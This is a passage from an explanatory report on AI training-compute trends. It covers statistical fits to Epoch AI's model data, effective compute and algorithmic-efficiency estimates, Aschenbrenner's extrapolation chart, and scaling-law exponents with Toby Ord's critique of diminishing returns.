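| All notable models | 1351.9 (3.27) | 1358.1 (3.27) | 1361.3 (3.28) | 1354.5 (3.24) |
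| Top ten, with AlphaGo | 239.3 (0.74) | 201.4 (0.63) | 195.1 (0.60) | 276.1 (1.02) |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo | 222.4 (0.53) | 201.5 (0.51) | 203.2 (0.54) | 261.6 (0.76) |
| Top ten language models | 151.2 (0.51) | 136.3 (0.42) | 135.7 (0.44) | 169.9 (0.64) |

For notable models, the straight line has the best (lowest) BIC, but hyperbolic growth predicts held-out models very slightly better. Which model fits best also depends on the sample. The kinked line beat the straight one in 42% of bootstrap rounds and the line with a jump beat it in 46%, with break dates ranging from 2013 to 2023. Epoch AI concludes that it can't rule out an acceleration.

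By the BIC, compute growth slowed among the top ten models. Both fits with a break beat the straight line in every bootstrap round, and the hyperbolic fit did worst. Cross-validation gives weaker evidence. Without the AlphaGo systems, a kink reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and a jump slightly increases it. There was probably a change around 2018, but accounting for it hardly improves predictions for models within the same period. It matters much more for extrapolation, which continues only the later segment.

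Other analysts have also seen the slowdown, though not in independent data. In 2023, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed the models in Epoch AI's database that came close to the previous compute record, and found that a kinked line fitted much better than a straight one. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* says that the compute of the largest models grew more slowly in the early 2020s, and suggests that demand for such models was weakening. Epoch AI tentatively offers another explanation. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

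### Two Go programs and a tenfold difference

The estimated growth rate after 2018 depends heavily on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind presented in 2017. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and the 2024 study treats them as outliers. Without them, the fitted growth after 2018 is a factor of 4.2 a year, or 1.7 million over ten years. Including them lowers those factors to 3.3 and 150,000. The two segments of the fitted line must meet at the break, so two very high points just before 2018 raise the start of the later segment and make it less steep. Epoch AI prefers the estimate without them, which it rounds to 4.

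The low figure of 3.3-fold growth a year "with AlphaGo" comes as much from fitting a kinked line as from including the Go programs. With both programs in the sample, the kinked line is the second-best shape, and a line with a jump has a BIC 6 points lower. After the jump, that line shows compute growing 4.35-fold a year, or 2.4 million-fold over ten years.

The compute estimates for these programs may also have been wrong. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A later version of Epoch AI's trend data lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, about 300 times less, with no explanation for the change. If the lower figure is right, AlphaGo Zero was an ordinary member of the top ten in 2017, and there was no reason to single it out.

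For the top language models, the choice between a kink and a jump affects the estimated growth rate even without any outliers. The BIC scores of the two fits differ by 0.6, which is no evidence for either. After mid-2020, the line with a kink grows 5.0-fold a year and the line with a jump grows 6.7-fold. Over ten years, compute would multiply by about 11 million at the first rate and 180 million at the second (calculated from the unrounded slopes). Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is consistent with growth of up to 7 times a year.

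### A good straight fit can hide a bend

Suppose compute grows by 0.8 OOM a year for seven years and then by 0.4 OOM a year for seven more, with no scatter. Although the slope halves, a single straight line fitted to evenly spaced points would still have an R² (the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for) of 0.97. On a 100 mm chart covering fourteen powers of ten, no point would lie more than 5 mm from the line.

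The fitted slope would be 0.6, the average of the two. Extending the line for ten years would give a million-fold increase, compared with 10,000-fold if growth continued at the rate seen at the end of the data.

R² is so high because compute rises by more than eight powers of ten over the fourteen years, and a bend of 0.7 powers of ten is small by comparison. The pattern of the misses is more informative than R², because the points lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, while random scatter would have no such order. But among real notable models, the typical miss is more than twice the size of this bend, so the pattern would be hard to see.

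Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to seven unusually large models released between September 2015 and December 2017, most of them game-playing or translation systems. The line has an R² of 0.95, which few fits to compute data exceed, and a doubling time of 3.0 months. From then until February 2022, the compute used by large models doubled every 8.7 months. Over ten years, the earlier rate would have multiplied compute by a trillion and the later one by 14,000.

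A recent bend is even harder to detect. The 2024 study excluded any break that would leave fewer than ten models on one side, which is sensible because a few data points can produce almost any slope. But the test therefore can't detect a slowdown until at least ten models have appeared after it.

### Why two early estimates disagreed

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 models, while Sevilla and colleagues found 5.7 months from 93 models released between 2012 and early 2022. To explain the difference, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their data for only the years OpenAI had covered. They got 3.7 months from 31 models, so having twice as many models made little difference. Extending the period to February 2022 raised the estimate to 5.7 months.

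The compute used for their later models, taken alone, doubled every 4.5 months. The line for the earlier models ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the later ones starts at about 5 × 10^19. Because of this drop, a single line through all the models is less steep than either separate line, so growth is slower over the whole period than in each part of it. Over ten years, compute would grow by a factor of 5.8 billion at the earlier models' rate, 110 million at the later models' rate and 2.2 million at the rate for all the models.

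Sevilla and colleagues favour the explanation that companies began to spend far more on a few flagship systems in late 2015, creating a separate group of large-scale models. Another reading is that a single trend slowed down after 2017. Without the large-scale group, compute doubled every 4.5 months before December 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, which is hardly a change. On their account, OpenAI's line would be steep because it runs from ordinary models in its early years to flagship systems in its last ones. They cite as evidence the jump in spending and the fact that the single fast trend did not continue.

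The weak point is the boundary of the large-scale group. The team picked out the large models by eye, chose a threshold that reproduced that selection, and said it was not confident in the distinction. Moving the threshold changed the slope only modestly, but the main results had just 16 large-scale models. Their training compute doubled every 9.9 months, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 17.1 months. Over ten years, that rate multiplies compute by about 4,500, with an interval from 130 to 49,000.

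In 2022, the best available line for the largest models implied growth of a few thousand times in a decade. Two years later, with more data and the top-ten definition, Epoch AI estimated a rate that implies growth of 1.7 million times. The newer figure is almost 400 times higher and lies far outside the older interval, even though the older fit allowed for random errors of up to a factor of 2 in each compute estimate. A bootstrap treats the definition of the group as given, so the older interval couldn't reflect the effect of changing that definition.

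### The current figure and the missing models

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still shows 5-fold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020. This agrees with the 2024 estimate for top language models, and the longer period has narrowed the interval to between 4 and 6. But an average since 2020 can stay at 5 for some time after growth has changed, and there is little public data on recent models.

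The latest model in Epoch AI's notable-model trend data is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025. Only GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, with Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26. The data include estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10^25) and a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2 × 10^25). Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are well represented, but most took less than 10^25. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and every Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) are missing.

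If the largest run had kept growing 5-fold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but Epoch AI lists no known run larger than Grok 4. Perhaps growth has slowed, or perhaps a company has trained a model on that scale without publishing the figures. It is hard to tell which from a list of the largest models, because both would leave a gap in the data. Models that fall short of the top five or ten are left out of the sample, so they don't lower the fitted line.

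When an estimate is missing or disputed, the fitted line also depends more on the remaining ones. Without the xAI models, GPT-4.5 would be the highest point on the chart. A line from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 shows compute growing 3.9-fold or 3.1-fold a year, depending on which of Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 is right. Over ten years, that would multiply compute by 900,000 or 74,000.

Random errors in the estimates widen the interval without changing the slope on average, but errors that grow over time do change it. If overestimation had grown steadily from nothing in 2018 to a factor of 3 in May 2024, it would have added 0.08 OOM a year to the slope and raised the ten-year multiplier nearly sixfold. Resampling the same estimates would not reveal this error. Epoch AI says it assumes its estimates are unbiased. This is a strong assumption for models whose compute is inferred from benchmark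 scores, because a new training method that improves scores with little extra compute would make a model's training compute look larger than it was. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by comparing such models with others of similar efficiency.

Improvements of this kind, which take little compute, are the main reason GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Language models first learn from a huge body of text (pre-training), then go through further training on particular skills and behaviour (post-training). Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made extra post-training much more productive. By a rough estimate, a model could then reach the same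 performance with a tenth of the pre-training.

In the article's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding. OpenAI chose instead to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

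Training compute covers only the final run, not the experiments before it. With those experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The case shows that the largest models and the best models can follow different trends. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have multiplied it by 56. Some of the larger models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. The 5x line describes the largest runs, and a forecaster who fitted only the most capable models from those years would have got a much flatter line.

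In 2025, Epoch AI expected the gap to be temporary. It reasoned that post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of total training compute, after which further gains would again require bigger runs. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would appear until 2027. Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would have passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because Grok 4's compute includes post-training and You's estimate covers only pre-training.

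A model's training compute is becoming harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one. If it should, some small recent models would move up to the frontier, and the slope would depend on this accounting rule as well as on the choice of models and years.

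## Effective compute and the gains credited to algorithms

Training compute counts the operations that chips actually perform. Many forecasts extend a larger quantity, effective compute, which also credits improvements in how developers train models. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, a developer who adopts it gains about as much as one who keeps the old method and buys three times as many chips. As a formula,

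effective compute = C(t) × M(t)

where C(t) is the physical training compute in year t, and M(t) is the efficiency multiplier: how many times less compute the methods of year t need than those of a reference date. At the reference date, M is 1. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2023 has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2023 terms.

Analysts can usually estimate C to within a factor of a few, but they have to infer M from how well models perform. Published estimates of M's growth range from no growth to 60-fold or more a year.

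### Adding two slopes

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log10 (effective compute) = log10 C + log10 M

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their slopes add on a logarithmic chart. Growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a factor of 3.16, looks modest on such a chart. If physical compute and efficiency both grow at that rate, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. Over ten years, each grows by a factor of 100,000, and effective compute grows by a factor of ten billion. Adding the two multipliers instead of their logarithms would give 200,000.

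Doubling times combine through their reciprocals. If physical compute doubles every 6 months and algorithmic efficiency every 8, effective compute doubles every 1 / (1/6 + 1/8) = 3.4 months, or grows about 11-fold a year. Errors in the two slopes also add, so if both are 0.1 OOM a year too high, the ten-year multiplier is 100 times too high.

### Aschenbrenner's chart

Perhaps the best-known chart of effective compute is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, claims that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He says this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph."

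The chart has calendar years on the horizontal axis and effective compute relative to GPT-4 on a logarithmic vertical axis. Labels next to it compare the models to people: GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, with an automated AI researcher further up. Aschenbrenner arrives at the heights by "counting the OOMs":

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (four years) | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
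|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOM | 2 to 3 OOM |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOM | 1 to 3 OOM |
| Total on the chart | 4.5 to 6 OOM | 3 to 6 OOM, best guess about 5 |

He puts the long-run trend at about 0.5 OOM a year for physical compute and the same for algorithms. The figure for physical compute comes from Epoch AI's data. For algorithms he relies mainly on image classifiers, where public data go back furthest, and on a similar estimate for language models. Four years at those rates would give 4 OOM, a tenth of the growth in his best guess of 5 OOM. Most of the difference disappears if the period is 4.8 years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027. A gain of 5 OOM is a factor of 100,000. In his illustration, if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading developer with that gain could train an equally good model in about a minute.

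A third component, which he calls "unhobbling", covers techniques that get more out of a trained model, such as letting it reason step by step, giving it tools, or training it on human feedback. The chart does not include it. He cites gains equivalent to more than 10 times the compute from step-by-step reasoning on mathematical problems, and a survey that found gains of 5 to 30 times from various techniques on many benchmarks. The essay's conclusion relies heavily on these gains, because he expects them to turn a chatbot into something like a remote worker.

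Critics found the units unclear and called the chart a rhetorical sketch. They have a point, since M depends on the reference method and the performance test, and the chart specifies neither. Aschenbrenner also sets out to measure all three components in effective compute, but concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on that scale. He does describe the chart as rough estimates, though, and says that its lines cover only base models.

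The school-age labels also drew objections. The three labels rank models but do not measure how much ability an OOM adds, and many different curves fit three points. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with people "difficult and flawed" but thinks it is informative, and he admits that GPT-4 beats good high schoolers at some tasks and fails at others. This unevenness is a reason not to extend the labels upwards, since a model could do far better than a graduate student on exams and still be unable to run a research project.

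The most important objection to extrapolating is that the chart assumes capability follows compute. Aschenbrenner replies that performance on real tasks also scales smoothly with the right measure, and cites a trend in GPT-4's coding results that spans a million-fold range of compute. This supports the claim that more compute brings improvement, but it doesn't show that five more orders of magnitude would bring the specific skills of a researcher, especially as each further multiple of compute tends to bring less improvement.

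He expects more than 10 orders of magnitude of growth this decade, then much slower growth after the early 2030s, once spending, chip specialisation and the supply of research talent can't keep rising so fast. He also sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls because developers run out of training text.

### Inferring efficiency from old models

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track how little compute a model needs to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the level chosen. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to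 have contributed little. Those same models might have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement is credited to algorithms.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one equation to all levels of performance at once. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

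L = L0 + a / N^α + b / D^β

L0 is the part of the error that no model can remove. Better algorithms are represented by replacing N (parameters) and D (data) with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2020 behaves like an older model with more parameters and data. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rates of the two effective values add up to the growth rate of M.

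"Algorithmic progress in language models" fits a statistical model to the published scores of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper's summary rounds these figures to 8 months and 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months means 15 halvings in a decade, for a ten-year multiplier of 2^15, or about 33,000. The rounded interval gives multipliers from about 380 to 17 million, and using the unrounded lower bound of 4.5 months raises the top of that range to about 107 million.

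That interval depends on the equation being correct. When the team pooled its ten best-performing versions of the equation, the median was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Over ten years, that range implies a gain of anywhere from about 110-fold to 10^24-fold.

Two weaknesses make the fit even less certain. Developers increased compute and improved algorithms at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects on the loss statistically. The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 paper, reports a critique by the economist Parker Whitfill, who found that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

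Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute rose about a million-fold. Together, these gains increased effective compute about 22 billion-fold, with physical compute contributing 58% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. But the 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a rate, and they found no efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models in their data. They also warned that some innovations might work only at large scale.

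### Later estimates and what they track

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broader measure of performance. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, then assumed that

capability = k × ln C + q

where k is the gain in score from more compute and q is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but not in training method, and found only three suitable families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 a year.

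The result is very sensitive to k. The first two LLaMA generations imply efficiency gains of 5 and 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20 times. With the errors on all three estimates included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Compounded over a decade, that range runs from no gain to a factor of 10^17.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher rates. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its researcher Aaron Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. A mean weighted by his own judgement of each level's reliability was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

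Each of Scher's lines is fitted to only a few models, often from a short period. The reduction in compute was 2-fold a year at one score level and 30,000-fold at another. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute, which annualises to a reduction of 5^12, or 244 million times a year.

A commenter on Scher's full post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high estimates. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still doubted the method, but agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress and forecast a roughly 13-fold reduction at one score level over the following year.

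The table converts these estimates into ten-year multipliers. It includes Scher's overall expectation for the year ahead and the personal best guess in the Epoch AI article, which covers all training, including post-training.

| Source | What it tracks | Gain per year (range) | Ten-year multiplier (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.8–5.3) | 33,000 (380 to 17 million) |
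| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models | 6x (1–50) | 60 million (1 to 10^17) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x (2–50) | 10 billion (1,000 to 10^17) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, measured | 16x to 60x | 10^12 to 6 × 10^17 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, expected | 20x (2–200) | 10^13 (1,000 to 10^23) |

Nobody proposes the highest of these rates as a forecast for a decade. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 60-fold every year for ten years, it would end up at about 35 million operations. A laptop can complete that many in a fraction of a second, which is less time than it would need just to read the training text.

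The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. Forecasts of the most capable models depend on frontier progress, which is how much further a developer can get with the best available methods and a given amount of compute. Catching up is easier because the first model can help to train the second. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but someone has to train the larger model first. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

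The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 paper is only about pre-training, while Scher's models include reasoning models. Reasoning models get part of their advantage from using more compute for each answer, which training compute does not include.

Even similar estimates may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar halving times: 8 months for training compute, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months from a study of prices. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall while training costs stay the same. Aschenbrenner's most dramatic example is that the cost of getting half the problems right on a mathematics benchmark fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. As he notes, this is also a running cost.

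### How the chart has fared

Aschenbrenner's line for physical compute was roughly right at first. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known training run grew by 0.59 OOM a year, slightly faster than his 0.5. By October 2026, his rate would put the largest run at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.5 times Grok 4. No public estimate is that high, though many of the latest models have no estimate.

Effective compute is harder to check, but the capability scores allow a rough test. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k at 0.168, a rise of d in the score corresponds to e^(d / 0.168) times as much compute. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 has 18 times GPT-4's effective compute and GPT-5 has about 520 times. These are gains of 0.65 and 1.1 OOM per year.

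GPT-5 is thus close to the 1 OOM a year that Aschenbrenner's two slopes add up to. But it is a reasoning model, and he counted gains from reasoning as unhobbling, which he left off the chart. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, fell well short of his line. The two results fit the chart less well than they fit his view that unhobbling would matter a great deal. The test is imprecise, however, because the values of k from the three LLaMA families put GPT-5's effective compute anywhere from 190 to 6,300 times GPT-4's.

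GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the formula counts its whole rise in score as an efficiency gain of at least 28-fold in under six months. After the fact, effective compute will always match capability, because M includes everything that physical compute does not explain. It is a testable forecast only if someone commits to a growth rate for M in advance, as Aschenbrenner did. His 0.5 OOM a year is lower than most later estimates, but those include some of what he called unhobbling.

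### Whether the multiplier is the same at every scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that M depends only on the date. If that is true, then on a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, better methods shift every point on the line left by the same distance. But a new method could also help large models more than small ones, which would make the line steeper. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed a parallel shift because they had too little data to test for anything else.

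Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the model that combined them achieved only 7.9-fold, so multiplying the factors can give the wrong total when innovations overlap. Including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which is about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper.

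To test whether scale could explain the shortfall, researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss that small models can achieve, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss that requires larger models. The researchers extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, which developers adopted around 2022, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Including the remaining innovations, the total gain was 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

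Much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore come from two old ones whose benefits grew as models got larger. The growth rate of M then depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models of increasing size. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year because the models keep getting bigger, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold.

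Both numbers are correct, but a forecaster can easily misuse the first. Effective compute in LSTM terms measures how large an LSTM would have to be to match the new model, so the forecaster has to read the new model's capability off the LSTM's curve, where each further multiple of compute achieves less. Reading it off the Transformer's steeper curve counts the same gain twice.

A scale-dependent gain also can't continue by itself. Suppose M grows as a power of physical compute:

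M = c × C^s, so effective compute = c × C^(1+s)

The formula now depends on time only through C. The slope of effective compute is (1 + s) times the slope of physical compute, and if physical compute stops growing, so does M. In the comparison with LSTMs, notable models' compute grows 4.1-fold a year while M grows 1.63-fold, which makes s about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in physical compute then multiplies M by about 2.2.

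The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extending the curves by several powers of ten, where a small error in slope matters as much as it does on a chart of compute over time. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, arrived at more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The 3,360-fold total is also lower than the older estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put that difference at 6.5-fold, but they treat the older estimate as covering 2012 to 2023. It was calculated for nine years, and over that period their own rate of 2.1-fold a year gives only about 800-fold, a 28-fold difference.

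Better data probably explains part of the remainder. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although their designs are not that different. Their training data changed much more, from lightly filtered web pages to heavily selected and partly machine-written text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined older and newer models with older and newer collections of text. On a naive reading, their results suggest that data accounted for most of the improvement from 2019 to 2024. Data gains need not depend on scale, and they may be a better explanation than scale dependence for why models kept improving in 2025, when training compute grew little.

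### Ten years of hardware and algorithms together

Physical compute for frontier language models currently grows 5-fold a year. If that continues and efficiency grows 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and after ten years it is 15^10, or about 6 × 10^11, times its starting level. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year instead, the multiple is 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14. These efficiency rates are the rounded central estimates from 2024 and 2025. Both fall well within the 2025 range of 1- to 50-fold a year, but the results differ by a factor of 1,024.

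The next table assumes that growth in physical compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for new chip capacity. It shows the ten-year multiplier for effective compute if efficiency keeps improving at the same pace, and if efficiency gains depend entirely on scale and slow down too.

| Efficiency growth at first | Physical compute stays at 5x | Slows to 2.5x, efficiency unaffected | Slows to 2.5x, efficiency tied to scale |
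|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 6 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 6x a year | 6 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^8 |

In the last column, efficiency growth falls from 3-fold to 1.9-fold a year in the first row and from 6-fold to 2.8-fold in the second. Treating the two slopes as independent would overstate the ten-year result by a factor of about 110 in the first row and more than 2,000 in the second. Efficiency probably depends only partly on scale, which would put the answer somewhere between the last two columns.

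## What a given multiple of compute buys in performance

People extend compute trends because they expect models trained with more compute to perform better. A second kind of chart, which plots performance against compute, shows how much better. Usually only its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of performance, not that performance grows exponentially.

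### Two kinds of straight line

On a chart of compute over time, a straight line means that compute multiplies by the same factor every year. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, it means that performance rises by the same amount each time compute multiplies by the same factor:

score = s + k × log10 C

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with one unit of compute and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase. A score of 50% then takes 10 units, 60% takes 100, and 70% takes 1,000. The first 10-point gain takes 9 extra units and the last takes 900, but both steps are equally wide on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis.

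OpenAI published a well-known chart of this kind in September 2024, when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a set of mathematics problems for elite high-school students. One panel plots accuracy against the compute used for training, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer the problems. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line in both.

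The philosopher Toby Ord calls these "log-x charts" in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He argues that their logarithmic horizontal axis makes sharply diminishing returns look like steady progress, whereas the more usual logarithmic vertical axis understates exponential growth by making it look steady. The o1 chart also has no numbers on its horizontal axes, so readers can't measure k from it.

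### Ord's argument

In a companion essay, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord describes AI's returns to compute as extremely poor. Each equal gain in o1's accuracy multiplies the compute required by a constant factor, so steady gains require exponentially growing resources. Computer scientists usually take such growth as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least with the current approach. Training shows a similar pattern. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but Ord thinks 70 times the resources should visibly improve anything.

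Brute force also typically needs exponentially more compute for steady gains in performance. Ord compares the o1 chart with *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran language models on the same problems up to thousands of times and took the best answer. Its results form nearly straight lines on a log-x chart between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but we can't tell from the shape of its line.

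His other example is o3, o1's successor. In OpenAI's announcement of o3, it scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, compared with 32% for o1. The most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute per task as the cheapest version of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI published no results for the two models at the same cost, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a larger budget. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark.

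Ord proposes comparing whole curves instead of single scores. He is more impressed by a curve that is steeper or levels off at a higher score than by one that shifts to the left, which only reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor.

Ord claims that AI progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of resources.

### The cost of halving the loss

The 2020 scaling law provides his most striking number. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. To halve the loss, compute must rise by a factor x for which

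x^(−0.05) = 1/2, so x = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1 million

A decade of growth at 4x a year, which multiplies compute by about a million, is therefore just enough to halve the loss once.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change this result. Kaplan and colleagues also derived an exponent of 0.054 from their other equations. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits newer training runs and gets 0.044 or 0.065, depending on whether the equation includes a floor below which loss can't fall.

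| Fit | Exponent | Increase in compute for a halving | Years at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, measured | 0.050 | 1 million-fold | 10 |
| 2020, derived | 0.054 | 380,000-fold | 9.3 |
| 2026, no floor | 0.044 | 7 million-fold | 11.4 |
| 2026, with a floor | 0.065 | 43,000-fold | 7.7 |

The last row describes a different halving from the others. With a floor, the law becomes

L = L0 + A × C^(−α)

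and only the part of the loss above L0 shrinks as a power of compute. In the 2026 fit, L0 is about 0.99. A model with a loss of 2.0 would need 43,000 times as much compute to halve the avoidable part, which would bring its loss to about 1.5. Halving the total would bring it almost down to the floor and take something like 10^30 times as much compute.

In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord says that a million-fold increase in compute halves the remaining error. This holds for the 2020 law, which has no floor. If "remaining error" means error that a better model could avoid, halving it takes about 25 times less compute under the newer fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also warns that leaving out the floor can make exponents look less than half as large as they are.

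The exponent may also change with scale. The 2026 runs fit better with two exponents, about 0.115 for small training runs and 0.032 for large ones. At the lower exponent, a halving takes 2.5 billion times as much compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, not universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to break down at much larger scales, because their equations for compute and for data eventually contradict each other.

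### From compute growth to yearly gains

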